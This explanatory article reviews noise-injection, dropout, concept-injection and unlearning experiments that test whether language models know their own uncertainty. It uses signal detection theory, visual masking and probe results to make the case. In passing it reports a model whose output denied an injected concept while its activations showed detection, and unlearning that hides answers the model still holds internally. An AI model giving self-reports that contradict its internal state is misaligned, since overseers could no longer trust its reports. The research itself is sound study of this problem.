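# What noise-injection and ablation experiments can and cannot reveal about a language model's self-knowledge

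## Background: perturbing a system and asking what it knows about itself

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When asked about itself, it will generate answers such as that it is confident, that it is only guessing, or that it notices nothing unusual. Conversation alone gives little evidence of whether these answers are related to the state of the network. Models are trained on text in which people describe their own minds, so a model can produce a fluent description of doubt whether or not anything inside it corresponds to doubt.

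Researchers try to get around this with noise-injection and ablation experiments. They deliberately change a model's input, activations or weights, so they know one fact about its condition independently of its output. They then ask the model about that condition and check the answer. The change is called a perturbation. The first-order task is the ordinary task the model performs, such as answering a history question. A report is the model's statement about its own state, its confidence or the perturbation, or a choice that indicates one of these.

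Psychologists and neuroscientists have run experiments like this on people and animals for more than a century, but the work on language models is recent. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes how Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, injected "thoughts" into models in 2025 and found that the models could at least sometimes detect and describe them. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of follow-up work and judged the results "fairly messy", with other factors explaining much of what had looked like introspection.

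### How a model gets from text to an answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, also called blocks. OLMo 3 32B, the open model used in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), has 64 blocks, and each of its vectors holds 5,120 numbers.

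Each block has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network). Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "it" can pick up something from the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP then processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its result to the vector instead of overwriting it, and researchers call the running total that passes from block to block the residual stream. After the last block, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

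A researcher can alter a language model's weights or its activations. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they stay the same for every text. The activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a particular text. Altering the weights changes the model for every input, whereas a change to the activations can be limited to a single sentence in a single run.

If a researcher disturbs the residual stream at the words of one sentence, later blocks receive the disturbance too, and attention can carry it to later tokens. The experiments are possible because the disturbance can reach the end of the prompt, where the model answers a question about that sentence.

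A model's logits give a rough indication of its uncertainty. A model that puts 97% of its probability on "Paris" is, in one sense, more certain of its answer than one that spreads its probability over a dozen cities. But a researcher reads the logits from outside the network, and the model's statements about itself may or may not be connected to them.

### The family of perturbations

Researchers disturb models in seven main ways:

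- Degraded input: the researcher blurs an image, scrambles words or adds distracting text, and leaves the network itself alone.
- Dropout: the researcher sets a random share of the activations to zero.
- Gaussian noise: the researcher adds to each activation a random number from a bell curve centred on zero.
- Concept injection: the researcher adds to the activations a vector that stands for a known concept, such as "bread".
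- Weight noise: the researcher adds random numbers to the weights, so that the disturbance is present for every text.
- Unlearning: the researcher trains the model further, so that it loses some chosen body of knowledge.
- Ablation: the researcher removes or replaces the output of a component, to see what depends on it.

*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) applies two kinds of random perturbation to a model's attention and MLP outputs. Dropout at rate p zeroes each number with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average unchanged. Gaussian noise adds a random value drawn from a bell curve to each number, and the curve's standard deviation sets the strength. Neither pushes the activations in a consistent direction or has a meaning.

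To build a concept vector, a researcher records the activations that a concept produces and subtracts the activations from a neutral comparison. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made an "all caps" vector by subtracting the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters. Rubin and colleagues take the average activation over a word in the phrase "Here is a word:" followed by that word, and subtract the same average for 99 other words. They then scale the vector against the model's own activations, so that a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as a typical token's and a strength of 4 adds one four times as long. Because a concept vector has content, it may steer the model towards related words, so a model that starts writing about bread after a "bread" vector is added has not necessarily noticed the change to its activations.

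### Visual masking, and why it raised the question of self-knowledge

Visual masking perturbs a person through the eyes. The experimenter flashes a target, such as a letter or a small disk, and shows a second image, the mask, just before it (forward masking) or just after it (backward masking). The mask makes the target hard to see, and sometimes people do not see it at all. In metacontrast, a form of backward masking, the mask surrounds the target without overlapping it. *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking* explains that this interference must happen mainly in the cortex, because the two images fall on different cells of the retina.

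According to Breitmeyer and Tapia (2011), in *Roles of contour and surface processing in microgenesis of object perception*, metacontrast is weak when target and mask appear together, strongest when the mask appears roughly 20 to 80 milliseconds after the target, and weak again once the gap between their onsets exceeds 150 milliseconds. Until a delayed mask appears, the person has received exactly the same input as on a trial without one. The mask must therefore be interrupting processing that the brain had begun but not finished, as *Common-onset masking terminates the temporal evolution of orientation repulsion* argues.

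Researchers have used masks to study vision since the late nineteenth century. *Visual masking* (Breitmeyer, 2008) recounts how researchers largely stopped studying consciousness for some decades under behaviourism, and later returned to masking to compare conscious with unconscious vision. The method is attractive because the experimenter can keep the target constant while varying its visibility, then ask viewers both what it was and whether they saw it.

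People's reports of what they perceive can differ from how well they perform on a task. In the 1880s, Charles Sanders Peirce and Joseph Jastrow had people compare pressures on a finger and rate their own experience from 0 to 3. People who reported no awareness of a difference still picked the right answer more often than chance, as the review *New methods, old questions* recounts. Later researchers produced similar results with masked and faint images, and they still argue over what these results prove. In an informal survey for *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, 94% of respondents believed in subliminal processing, and 64% thought that nobody had convincingly demonstrated it.

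The wording of a question can change the answer. Breitmeyer and Tapia describe an experiment in which the same four observers judged either the darkness of a masked disk or its shape. Masking was strongest for shape at a gap of 10 milliseconds and for darkness at 40. At 10 milliseconds the observers could hardly make out the shape, yet the surface still looked about 70% as dark, relative to its background, as it did without a mask. Whether they "saw the disk" therefore depends on which attribute the question is about. Perception researchers call the attribute an observer uses to answer the criterion content. Asking a language model whether something "unusual" has happened also leaves the criterion content unspecified.

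Neuroscientists also disturb the brain directly. A magnetic pulse to the back of the head can make people miss a letter. Breitmeyer reports that this happens when the pulse comes either about 30 milliseconds before the letter or about 100 milliseconds after it. Such a pulse is more like adding noise to activations than a mask is. The counterpart of ablation is a lesion or a temporary shutdown of a brain region. Breitmeyer and Tapia cite work on macaques in which switching off one visual area, V4, impaired the animals' judgment of shape but not hue.

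### Signal detection theory

Someone who says "I saw nothing" may have seen nothing, or may have had a faint impression and thought it too weak to mention. Early researchers explained such cases by assuming a fixed internal threshold below which a stimulus does not register. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* explains that psychophysics has since replaced that idea with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to distinguish stimuli from their readiness to say yes.

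The theory assumes that every trial, with or without a target, leaves the observer with some amount of internal evidence. The amount varies at random. Trials with a target yield more of it on average, but the two ranges overlap. The observer answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a chosen level, the criterion. A "yes" when the target is present counts as a hit, and a "yes" when it is absent counts as a false alarm. From the rates of the two comes sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime":

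d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance along a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% gives 0, about 84% gives 1, and about 16% gives −1. The criterion has its own formula, which *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* uses alongside the one for d':

c = −0.5 × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

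A positive c means that the observer leans towards "no", and a negative c means a lean towards "yes".

Suppose that two observers, Ana and Ben, each go through 1,000 trials with a faint target and 1,000 trials without one.

| | Hits | False alarms | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 841 | 159 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Ben | 500 | 23 | 0.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

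Ana and Ben are equally good at telling whether a target is present, but Ben needs more evidence before he says one is. Ana catches 84% of the targets and Ben only half, so she looks much better if we count only hits, though Ben looks better if we count only false alarms. Overall accuracy is misleading too, because Ana is right on 84% of trials and Ben on 74%. The conclusion that they are equally good assumes that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width in both kinds of trial.

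Language models show the same pattern. Fornasiere and colleagues gave Olmo 3.1 32B a single sentence and asked whether they had perturbed its processing. The model rarely said yes, but when given two sentences, it was highly accurate at picking the perturbed one. By comparing snapshots from successive stages of training, they traced this reluctance to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. After that stage, the model also said yes less often to questions with no right answer, such as whether a coin had landed on heads, but just as often as before when yes was correct. They conclude that the training raised the model's criterion without changing its sensitivity. A researcher who asked only the yes-or-no question might well have concluded that the model could not detect the noise.

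The judgments described so far are about the world, such as whether a target was present or whether the answer is A or B. The theory calls these type 1 judgments. A type 2 judgment is about whether one's own answer was right. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) explains how to score type 2 judgments. High confidence in a correct answer counts as a type 2 hit, and high confidence in a wrong one as a type 2 false alarm. Type 2 sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their correct answers from their errors, regardless of how confident they are in general. This sensitivity tends to rise when the type 1 task gets easier, so researchers often report metacognitive efficiency (meta-d'/d') instead.

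The scheme applies to language models with little change. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) asks a model "Do you know the answer to the following question?" and counts a yes as a hit if the model's answer is correct and as a false alarm if it is wrong. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) also adopts d', the criterion and meta-d'.

Questions about perturbation fit the scheme less neatly. When a researcher asks a model whether its activations have changed, the researcher has fixed the right answer in advance, as with a faint target on a screen. The model's answer is therefore scored as a type 1 judgment, even though it concerns the model's internal state. "Are you sure of your answer?" calls for a type 2 judgment. A model could do well on either kind of question and badly on the other, so success at detecting noise does not by itself show that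 the model knows when it is likely to be wrong.

### Four claims an experiment might support

Suppose a researcher asks a model what year a minor treaty took effect, and the model answers "1874". The researcher asks whether that is right, and the model outputs "I am not sure". Someone who says this model knows it is uncertain could be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

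The weakest claim is that the model has a readable state, meaning that an outside instrument can read its uncertainty from its activations. The usual instrument is a linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on recorded activations without changing the model. If a probe can tell the questions the model will get right from those it will get wrong, the model's uncertainty is readable. This finding doesn't depend on what the model writes about its confidence, so it would hold even if the model wrote "I am certain".

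Rubin and colleagues found the same kind of gap for location instead of uncertainty. They showed a model nine numbered sentences, perturbed one of them and asked which it was. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, a probe on the activations found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, the chance rate. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Before any training, with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, against 11.3% in a control with shuffled labels. A probe can therefore read a state even from a network that has learned nothing. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) reports a related gap in a fully trained Qwen model. The model's output denied that anyone had injected a concept, while its residual stream showed clear signs of detection that faded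 in the last layers.

A report is state-dependent if it changes when the model's internal state changes, by whatever route. To test for this, the researcher adds noise while the model works on the treaty question and checks whether "I am not sure" becomes more frequent. This rules out remarks the model would have made anyway. Lindsey calls this requirement grounding and points out that even a true self-description can fail it. For example, a model may say that it is a transformer because it learned to say so in training, without inspecting anything. But a report can also meet the requirement without the model inspecting its state. The noise might garble the date, and the model might then hedge because it sees a strange answer in its own text. Or the noise might make hedging phrases more likely everywhere, even after a question about the colour of snow.

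For a model to have privileged access, its report must also carry information about its internal state that the input and the visible output do not supply. If the treaty is obscure, anyone who reads the question can guess that the model will be unsure of the date, and the model may be doing no better than that reader. The natural test is to give the question and the answer to an outsider, perhaps a second model or a classifier that sees only the text, and see whether it predicts the first model's errors as well as the first model does. Perturbing the activations helps here because the prompt is identical with and without the noise. It stops helping once the model has written something that reveals the noise. In Lindsey's example, researchers steer a model towards some topic, and the model recognises its own obsession by reading the first few sentences it has written.

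The strongest claim is that a model does second-order monitoring, meaning that one of its computations represents another rather than just carrying it out. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) explains why accurate reports cannot establish this. It describes a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of an activation vector passes some threshold. The rule could be highly reliable, and its output would depend directly on the internal state rather than on the text, but it would not monitor anything. Similarly, in the treaty case, some piece of wiring could raise the score of the words "not sure" whenever the probabilities over possible dates are flat, without the network ever representing the fact that 1874 was a guess.

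Singh and colleagues compare an ordinary computer program, which uses the values in its memory, with a reflective one, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A model that monitored itself in this way would have an internal state that meant roughly "that date was a guess", and could use it for more than one purpose, such as hedging a later sentence or declining a bet. They would also want the state to respond to guessing itself, and not to other things that flatten the probabilities. Lindsey sets a similar requirement, called metacognitive representation, and grants that the 2025 experiments offer only indirect evidence for it. Researchers disagree about how much any existing experiment shows beyond state-dependent reports.

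The ranking applies to what a report can show. A report that draws on privileged access is always state-dependent, and the information behind it must be somewhere in the activations, although a simple probe might not find it. Monitoring could also happen inside a network without affecting its output, and asking the model would then not reveal it.

None of the four is a claim about conscious experience. Even in people, scores of this kind can diverge from experience. Fleming and Lau give the example of someone who vividly hallucinates a target and reports it with complete confidence. The experimenter records a confident error, which lowers the person's type 2 sensitivity despite the vivid experience. The reverse can happen in blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. Some of them have a hunch that something is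 there, which can raise their type 2 sensitivity above chance even though they still deny seeing anything.

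## Choosing a perturbation, and whether the uncertainty it causes resembles real uncertainty

A researcher who wants to make a model uncertain can interfere with its input, activations or weights. The choice limits what a later report of doubt can show, and affects how closely the induced uncertainty resembles the uncertainty a model has about a question it cannot answer.

### Input, activations or weights

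Suppose a researcher scrambles half the words in a question about a treaty, and the model writes "I am not sure". Anyone who read the scrambled question would expect doubt, so the answer is no evidence that the report draws on the model's internal state. Degraded input is realistic, since people send models typos and blurred photographs every day. Some input changes are also hard to spot, such as shuffling the worked examples that precede a question. But the new order is still in the prompt, so any other model given that prompt has the same information.

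Adding noise to the activations doesn't change the text of the prompt. The researcher can also add it to only one sentence's activations, so that it affects the later question about that sentence only through attention.

Weight noise doesn't show in the prompt either, but it affects how the model processes the sentence, the question and its own reply. If the reply is that nothing has changed, the model may have failed to detect the noise, or the noise may have damaged the model's ability to answer the question.

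The two internal sites are not entirely separate. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, argue that noise in the weights has much the same effect as noise in the activations. An MLP neuron multiplies each input hⱼ by a weight θⱼ, sums the results and adds a constant γ, its bias. Adding the same random number ε to every weight gives

Σ(θⱼ + ε)hⱼ + γ = Σθⱼhⱼ + (γ + εΣhⱼ)

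which is what the neuron would compute with its old weights and a shifted bias. If the inputs add up to roughly the same total for every text, the shift is roughly constant too, and a researcher can imitate it by adding noise to the activations. The argument relies on a single ε for all of a neuron's weights. With a separate random number for each weight, the shift becomes Σεⱼhⱼ, which depends on which inputs are active, so the match is looser.

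The main drawback of working inside the network is that it can produce states the model never reaches in use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with natural states that fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the state at (r, 0) with the vertical coordinate of the state at (0, r) gives (r, r). This point is r√2 from the centre, outside the disc, even though each coordinate occurs in natural states. Grant and colleagues then tested three common ways of editing activations in real models, and all three produced states that differed measurably from the natural ones.

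An unnatural state may do no harm. If the next layer's weights map the change to zero, that layer's output stays the same. But if the change activates a pathway that is dormant in normal use, the model can produce the expected behaviour for an unexpected reason. For example, heavy noise might lead a model to write "I feel uncertain" through a pathway that plays no part when the model is ordinarily unsure. The three methods were all targeted edits, but random noise can also push a model's state outside the natural range.

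Weaker noise reduces the problem, but the right strength differs greatly between models. Fornasiere and colleagues looked for the strongest Gaussian noise at which a model still answered at least 95% of very easy comprehension questions correctly. The limit was a standard deviation of 0.004 for Mistral-Small-24B and 0.27 for Seed-OSS-36B, nearly seventy times as much.

### The arithmetic of dropout, Gaussian noise and unlearning

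In symbols, with hᵢ for one entry of an activation vector and θ for all the model's weights, the three perturbations that matter most here are:

- Dropout: hᵢ becomes 0 with probability p, and hᵢ/(1 − p) otherwise.
- Gaussian noise: hᵢ becomes hᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ has mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
- Gradient-ascent unlearning: θ becomes θ + λ∇ℓ(θ), over many steps.

At a dropout rate of 0.16, an activation of 2 becomes 0 in 16% of cases and about 2.38 in the rest, so its average is still 2. The disturbance is proportional to the activation, so an activation of zero stays at zero. Gaussian noise instead disturbs every activation by the same typical amount.

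Many recent models were trained without dropout, and applying it can damage them more than adding noise does. When Liu and colleagues randomly dropped 1% of the outputs of upper MLP layers, accuracy on a commonsense quiz fell from 70.1% to 67.5%. With added noise, accuracy was 70.8%.

In the unlearning formula, ℓ is the loss, which is high when the model gives the right answers a low probability. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Unlearning adds this gradient instead of subtracting it as ordinary training does, so each step of size λ makes the right answers in a chosen "forget set" less probable.

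A model that has unlearned material differs from one that never learned it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found that a single round of unlearning left the model's internal representations largely intact. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that existing methods mostly suppress the answer at the output, while the hidden states (the activations between layers) retain the knowledge. If such a model writes "I don't know", it is hard to say whether the report is true, because the model can't produce the answer but a probe might still find it in the hidden states.

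### Ignorance and ambiguity

A model may be unsure because it lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because the question has more than one good answer (aleatoric uncertainty). *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) gives two medical examples. The question of which hormone is missing in type 1 diabetes has one answer, insulin. Several drugs treat type 2 diabetes, so a well-informed model that has to name one should spread its probability over them. Other questions are ambiguous only because they leave something out. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?"

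Tomov and colleagues divide a model's total uncertainty as follows:

CE(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

Here p is the model's distribution over answers and p\* is the true distribution. The entropy H(p\*) measures the ambiguity, or how widely the right answers are spread. The divergence KL(p\* ‖ p) measures the ignorance, or how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. An observer who sees only the model's answers can't calculate this divergence, because it requires p\*.

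For instance, a model might split its probability evenly between Elsa and Anna when asked to name a princess in *Frozen*. Tomov and colleagues used mentions in Wikipedia to estimate the true distribution as 67% Elsa and 33% Anna, so the model's ignorance is only about 0.06. Another model might split evenly between Canberra and Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia. Its answers are just as spread out, but its ignorance is ln 2, or about 0.69. Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula based on the model's distribution alone can separate such cases.

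They also tested how well existing methods rank questions by the model's ignorance, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures their spread, scored between 0.73 and 0.91 across six models on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, but only between 0.52 and 0.59 on a set of questions with several right answers. Linear probes scored 0.65–0.75 on TriviaQA and 0.57–0.65 on the other set.

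Tomov and colleagues treated each quiz question as having one right answer, but Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, estimate that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous. They also found that uncertainty measures predict errors better on unambiguous questions. An experimenter who adds noise to make a model ignorant should therefore choose questions with a single right answer. Otherwise, a wide spread of answers may come from the ambiguity of the question rather than from the noise or from ignorance.

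### Artificial uncertainty

Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested whether uncertainty caused by dropout or unlearning resembles real uncertainty. To learn what uncertainty looks like in a model's activations, a probe needs examples of the model getting things wrong. Models now answer many older datasets almost perfectly, so Hager and colleagues proposed creating errors by damaging the model.

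They worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Llama-8B), Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B. To damage a model, they either applied dropout to its attention layers or used gradient ascent to make it unlearn 11,679 easy science questions. They then gave the damaged model 1,000 easy questions, half on science and half on common sense, all of which the intact model could answer with over 90% accuracy. They recorded the damaged model's final hidden state on each question and trained a linear probe to predict from that state whether the answer was right. They then applied the probe to the intact model as it worked on hard questions. For comparison, they trained a base probe in the same way on the intact model.

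If artificial uncertainty looked nothing like real uncertainty, the probe should fail when it is transferred from the damaged model to the intact one. The hard questions came from GPQA, a set of science questions written by experts, and from the science and technology part of MMLU-Pro. The probe read the hidden state either before or after the model answered. The two datasets, three models and two positions made 12 settings.

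The main measure was the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Confidence of 90% scores 0.81 if the answer is wrong and 0.01 if it is right, so lower scores are better. The score depends both on how well the probe separates right answers from wrong ones and on whether its confidence is too high or too low overall. AUROC measures only the separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

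Dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of the 12 settings, and unlearning improved it in 10. AUROC fell in 6 settings with dropout and in 8 with unlearning.

Probing Llama-8B before it answers GPQA questions shows how a Brier score can improve so much with so little change in separation. The score fell from 0.719 for the base probe to 0.267 for the dropout probe. But Llama-8B got only 24.7% of these questions right, so ignoring the model and giving 24.7% confidence every time would score 0.247 × 0.753 = 0.186, which is better than either probe.

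The average level of confidence accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Hager and colleagues also report the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which was 0.728 for the base probe and 0.275 for the dropout probe. If both probes were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was about 97.5% and 52.2%. A constant guess misses by its squared distance from the true accuracy, on top of the unavoidable 0.186:

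- Constant 97.5%: 0.728² + 0.186 = 0.716
- Constant 52.2%: 0.275² + 0.186 = 0.262

These scores are close to those of the real probes. Dropout training lowered the probe's confidence from near certainty to about even odds, but AUROC rose only from 0.550 to 0.592.

The result looks better for Llama-8B on MMLU-Pro, probed after the answer. Accuracy was 36.6%, so a constant guess would score 0.232, and the dropout probe scored 0.219. The dropout probe must have carried some information about individual questions, which its AUROC of 0.708 confirms. However, the base probe had an AUROC of 0.741, so it separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, though with far too much confidence.

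| Test set and model | Probe position | Constant guess | Brier, base | Brier, dropout | AUROC, base | AUROC, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Llama-8B | before | 0.186 | 0.719 | 0.267 | 0.550 | 0.592 |
| GPQA, Llama-8B | after | 0.186 | 0.494 | 0.227 | 0.685 | 0.624 |
| GPQA, Phi-4 | before | 0.247 | 0.312 | 0.300 | 0.502 | 0.571 |
| GPQA, Phi-4 | after | 0.247 | 0.396 | 0.292 | 0.591 | 0.574 |
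| GPQA, Gemma-12B | before | 0.219 | 0.663 | 0.585 | 0.466 | 0.487 |
| GPQA, Gemma-12B | after | 0.219 | 0.598 | 0.531 | 0.486 | 0.529 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama-8B | before | 0.232 | 0.552 | 0.252 | 0.558 | 0.563 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama-8B | after | 0.232 | 0.423 | 0.219 | 0.741 | 0.708 |
| MMLU-Pro, Phi-4 | before | 0.218 | 0.219 | 0.241 | 0.636 | 0.542 |
| MMLU-Pro, Phi-4 | after | 0.218 | 0.265 | 0.206 | 0.683 | 0.655 |
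| MMLU-Pro, Gemma-12B | before | 0.249 | 0.453 | 0.365 | 0.467 | 0.492 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma-12B | after | 0.249 | 0.387 | 0.301 | 0.732 | 0.694 |

The dropout probe beats the constant guess in only 2 of the 12 settings. The comparison is a little unfair, because the guess is based on the model's accuracy on the hard questions, which is supposed to be unknown in this experiment. But a guess of 50% requires no knowledge, always scores 0.25, and still beats the dropout probe in 8 settings. AUROC rose in the six settings where the base probe was close to chance and fell in the six where it had been doing better. Hager and colleagues recognise that most of the benefit is in calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, and compare their method to adjusting a probe's confidence after training.

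Two of their other results support the same conclusion. Llama-8B's base probe scored 0.743 on GPQA when they trained it only on questions the intact model had answered correctly, and 0.542 when the training data included 10% errors. They hadn't perturbed the model in either case, so seeing more failures is enough to make a probe more cautious and improve its score on hard questions. On ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions that the models answer with at least 92.9% accuracy, the dropout probe did worse than the base probe in five of six settings, as one would expect if it had become less confident in general.

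There is some evidence that artificial uncertainty resembles real uncertainty. A probe that learned only from a damaged model's mistakes on easy questions can tell an intact model's right answers from its wrong ones on MMLU-Pro, with AUROCs of about 0.7 for Llama-8B and Gemma-12B, so the two kinds of failure must share something in the activations. But the base probe, which learned from the few natural mistakes in its training data, did at least as well in those settings. The experiment therefore doesn't show that artificial uncertainty is a better guide than a small amount of real uncertainty.

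The resemblance also has limits. Hager and colleagues compared Llama-8B's hidden states with and without dropout, using a similarity measure (CKA) that equals 1 when two sets of states have the same structure. CKA was 0.820 at a dropout rate of 0.04, 0.514 at 0.16 (the rate they used for this model), and 0.379 at 0.24. As they raised the rate, the Brier score generally improved at first and then got worse. They attribute the worsening to the hidden states drifting too far from those of the intact model.

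They also compared dropout in attention layers with dropout in MLP layers. For Llama-8B on GPQA, probed before the answer, dropout in attention gave a Brier score of 0.267 and dropout in the MLPs gave 0.550. After the answer, the gap was much smaller, at 0.227 against 0.242. They conclude that dropout works better in early layers than in late ones. Their explanation is that noise added earlier passes through more of the model's normal processing and so looks more like ordinary uncertainty. But every block contains both kinds of layer, with attention first, so the experiment did not compare early blocks with late blocks.

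Hager and colleagues also tested whether ambiguity could substitute for ignorance, since ambiguous questions are easy to find and using them would avoid damaging the model. They trained probes to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones on 1,000 examples from AmbigQA, then applied the probes to the same hard questions. The Brier score improved in 8 of 12 settings, compared with 11 for dropout, and AUROC fell by an average of 0.046, compared with 0.006. For Llama-8B on GPQA, probed after the answer, AUROC fell from 0.685 to 0.435, which is worse than chance. The ambiguity probes were clearly poor detectors of ignorance, but the type of uncertainty may not be the only reason they did worse than the dropout probes, because they had also learned from different questions and labels.

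### Noise-enhanced sampling

Liu and colleagues use noise without trying to make a damaged model resemble an intact one. They want to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but wrong answers. A common method is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. The answers can differ because models usually pick each token partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token. Liu and colleagues add a second source of variation inside the network:

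1. Draw a vector of random numbers between 0 and a maximum, α.
2. Add it to the MLP activations in the upper layers while the model writes an answer at temperature 0.5.
3. Repeat with a fresh vector until there are ten answers.
4. Count how often each final answer occurs and calculate the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is an answer's share of the total.
5. Flag the most common answer as a likely hallucination if the entropy exceeds a threshold.

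In their small example, a model solves a word problem three times and gets 3, 3 and 4. The two answers have shares of 67% and 33%, and the entropy, in base-10 logarithms, is 0.275. Complete agreement would give an entropy of 0.

For each answer, they use the same noise vector in every perturbed layer, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream and independent noise in different layers would partly cancel out. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the AUROC for telling Llama-3.2-3B's hallucinations from its correct answers was 0.765 without noise, 0.802 with independent noise and 0.827 with shared noise.

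The main case study used Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K, with α set to 0.07 in layers 20 to 32. Noise raised AUROC from 0.716 to 0.761. Accuracy, judged by the most common of the ten answers, went from 23.6% to 24.1%, so the noise had not made the model worse. Average AUROC rose in all 18 combinations of six models and three datasets, by between 0.0002 and 0.067. The gains were largest on mathematics and smallest on TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the effects of noise build up over the steps of a long calculation, whereas a quiz answer takes only a few words. Most of the method's performance still comes from ordinary sampling. They chose α for each model and dataset using validation data.

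The form of the noise matters little. Gaussian noise with matching limits did about as well as uniform noise, and so did noise in the attention layers. Liu and colleagues also compared different depths, which Hager and colleagues had not done. On a commonsense quiz, AUROC was 0.676 without noise, 0.700 with noise in the lower layers, 0.697 in the middle and 0.691 near the top. Liu and colleagues tuned the noise strength separately at each depth, so this is weak evidence that noise works better in lower layers.

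They also tried an input perturbation, shuffling the worked examples in the prompt for Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, this slightly lowered AUROC from 0.765 to 0.761, while adding noise to the activations raised it to 0.827. On TriviaQA, the two methods gave nearly equal AUROCs of 0.783 and 0.785, and combining them gave 0.792.

Liu and colleagues interpret each noise vector as a slightly different model that would fit the training data about as well. On this view, disagreement between the variants reflects ignorance, while variation due to temperature reflects mainly ambiguity. They measured the two separately on the mathematics problems and found a correlation of 0.58, so noise adds information that temperature does not provide. Treating disagreement between the variants as a sign of ignorance is reasonable when each problem has one right answer. Tomov and colleagues show that it is not reliable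 for questions with several right answers, because each model might give a different correct one.

Entropy can also miss stable mistakes. A model that thoroughly learned a false date may give it ten times out of ten despite the noise, and the entropy will then be 0. *Position*, an opinion paper on uncertainty methods for language models, objects for this reason that most of these methods measure whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are correct.

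Neither line of work asks the model about itself. Hager and colleagues read its uncertainty from its hidden states with a probe they trained. Liu and colleagues infer it from how much ten answers vary across separate runs, but the model has access to only one answer in each run, so it cannot observe that variation. These experiments therefore support only the claim that a model has a readable state, and Liu and colleagues' evidence for it is less direct because they disturb the activations but read the answers. Researchers could check a model's reports against either measure, but they would still have to collect the reports.

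## Matching performance before comparing reports: lessons from visual masking

Suppose a researcher adds noise to a model's activations, and the model starts to write "I am not sure" more often. The noise has probably made the model less accurate too, so the extra doubt may reflect only the extra mistakes. To find out whether noise also affects the reports apart from its effect on accuracy, the researcher has to compare conditions with equal accuracy. Vision researchers have the same problem with visual masks, which lower people's accuracy as well as the share of targets they say they saw.

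### The performance confound

In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009) flashed words for 29 milliseconds to ten epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains. On some trials a mask followed the word. The patients judged each word's emotional meaning, and their average d' was 2.24 without the mask and 0.02 with it. Visible words produced a significant response at 68.8% of the electrodes, and masked words at 24.4%.

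The patients could do the task only with the visible words, so the additional brain activity might reflect better processing of the word, or the work of answering, rather than awareness. Gaillard and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They doubt that researchers can usually equate performance, because better performance is probably a consequence of conscious access. If so, matching performance removes part of the effect under study. *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness* (Morales, Chiang and Lau, 2015) takes the opposite view and treats any difference in performance as a potential confound.

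Comparing only the trials that people got right makes accuracy 100% in both conditions, but it doesn't fully match performance because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Morales and colleagues examine an experiment by Lamy, Salti and Bar-Haim in which people said which quarter of a display held a target and whether they had seen it. A guess is right 25% of the time. If people are right on 40% of the trials they call unseen, the simplest account is that they processed the target on 20% of those trials and guessed on the other 80%. Their guesses would be right on another 20% of the trials, so half of the correct "unseen" answers would be luck.

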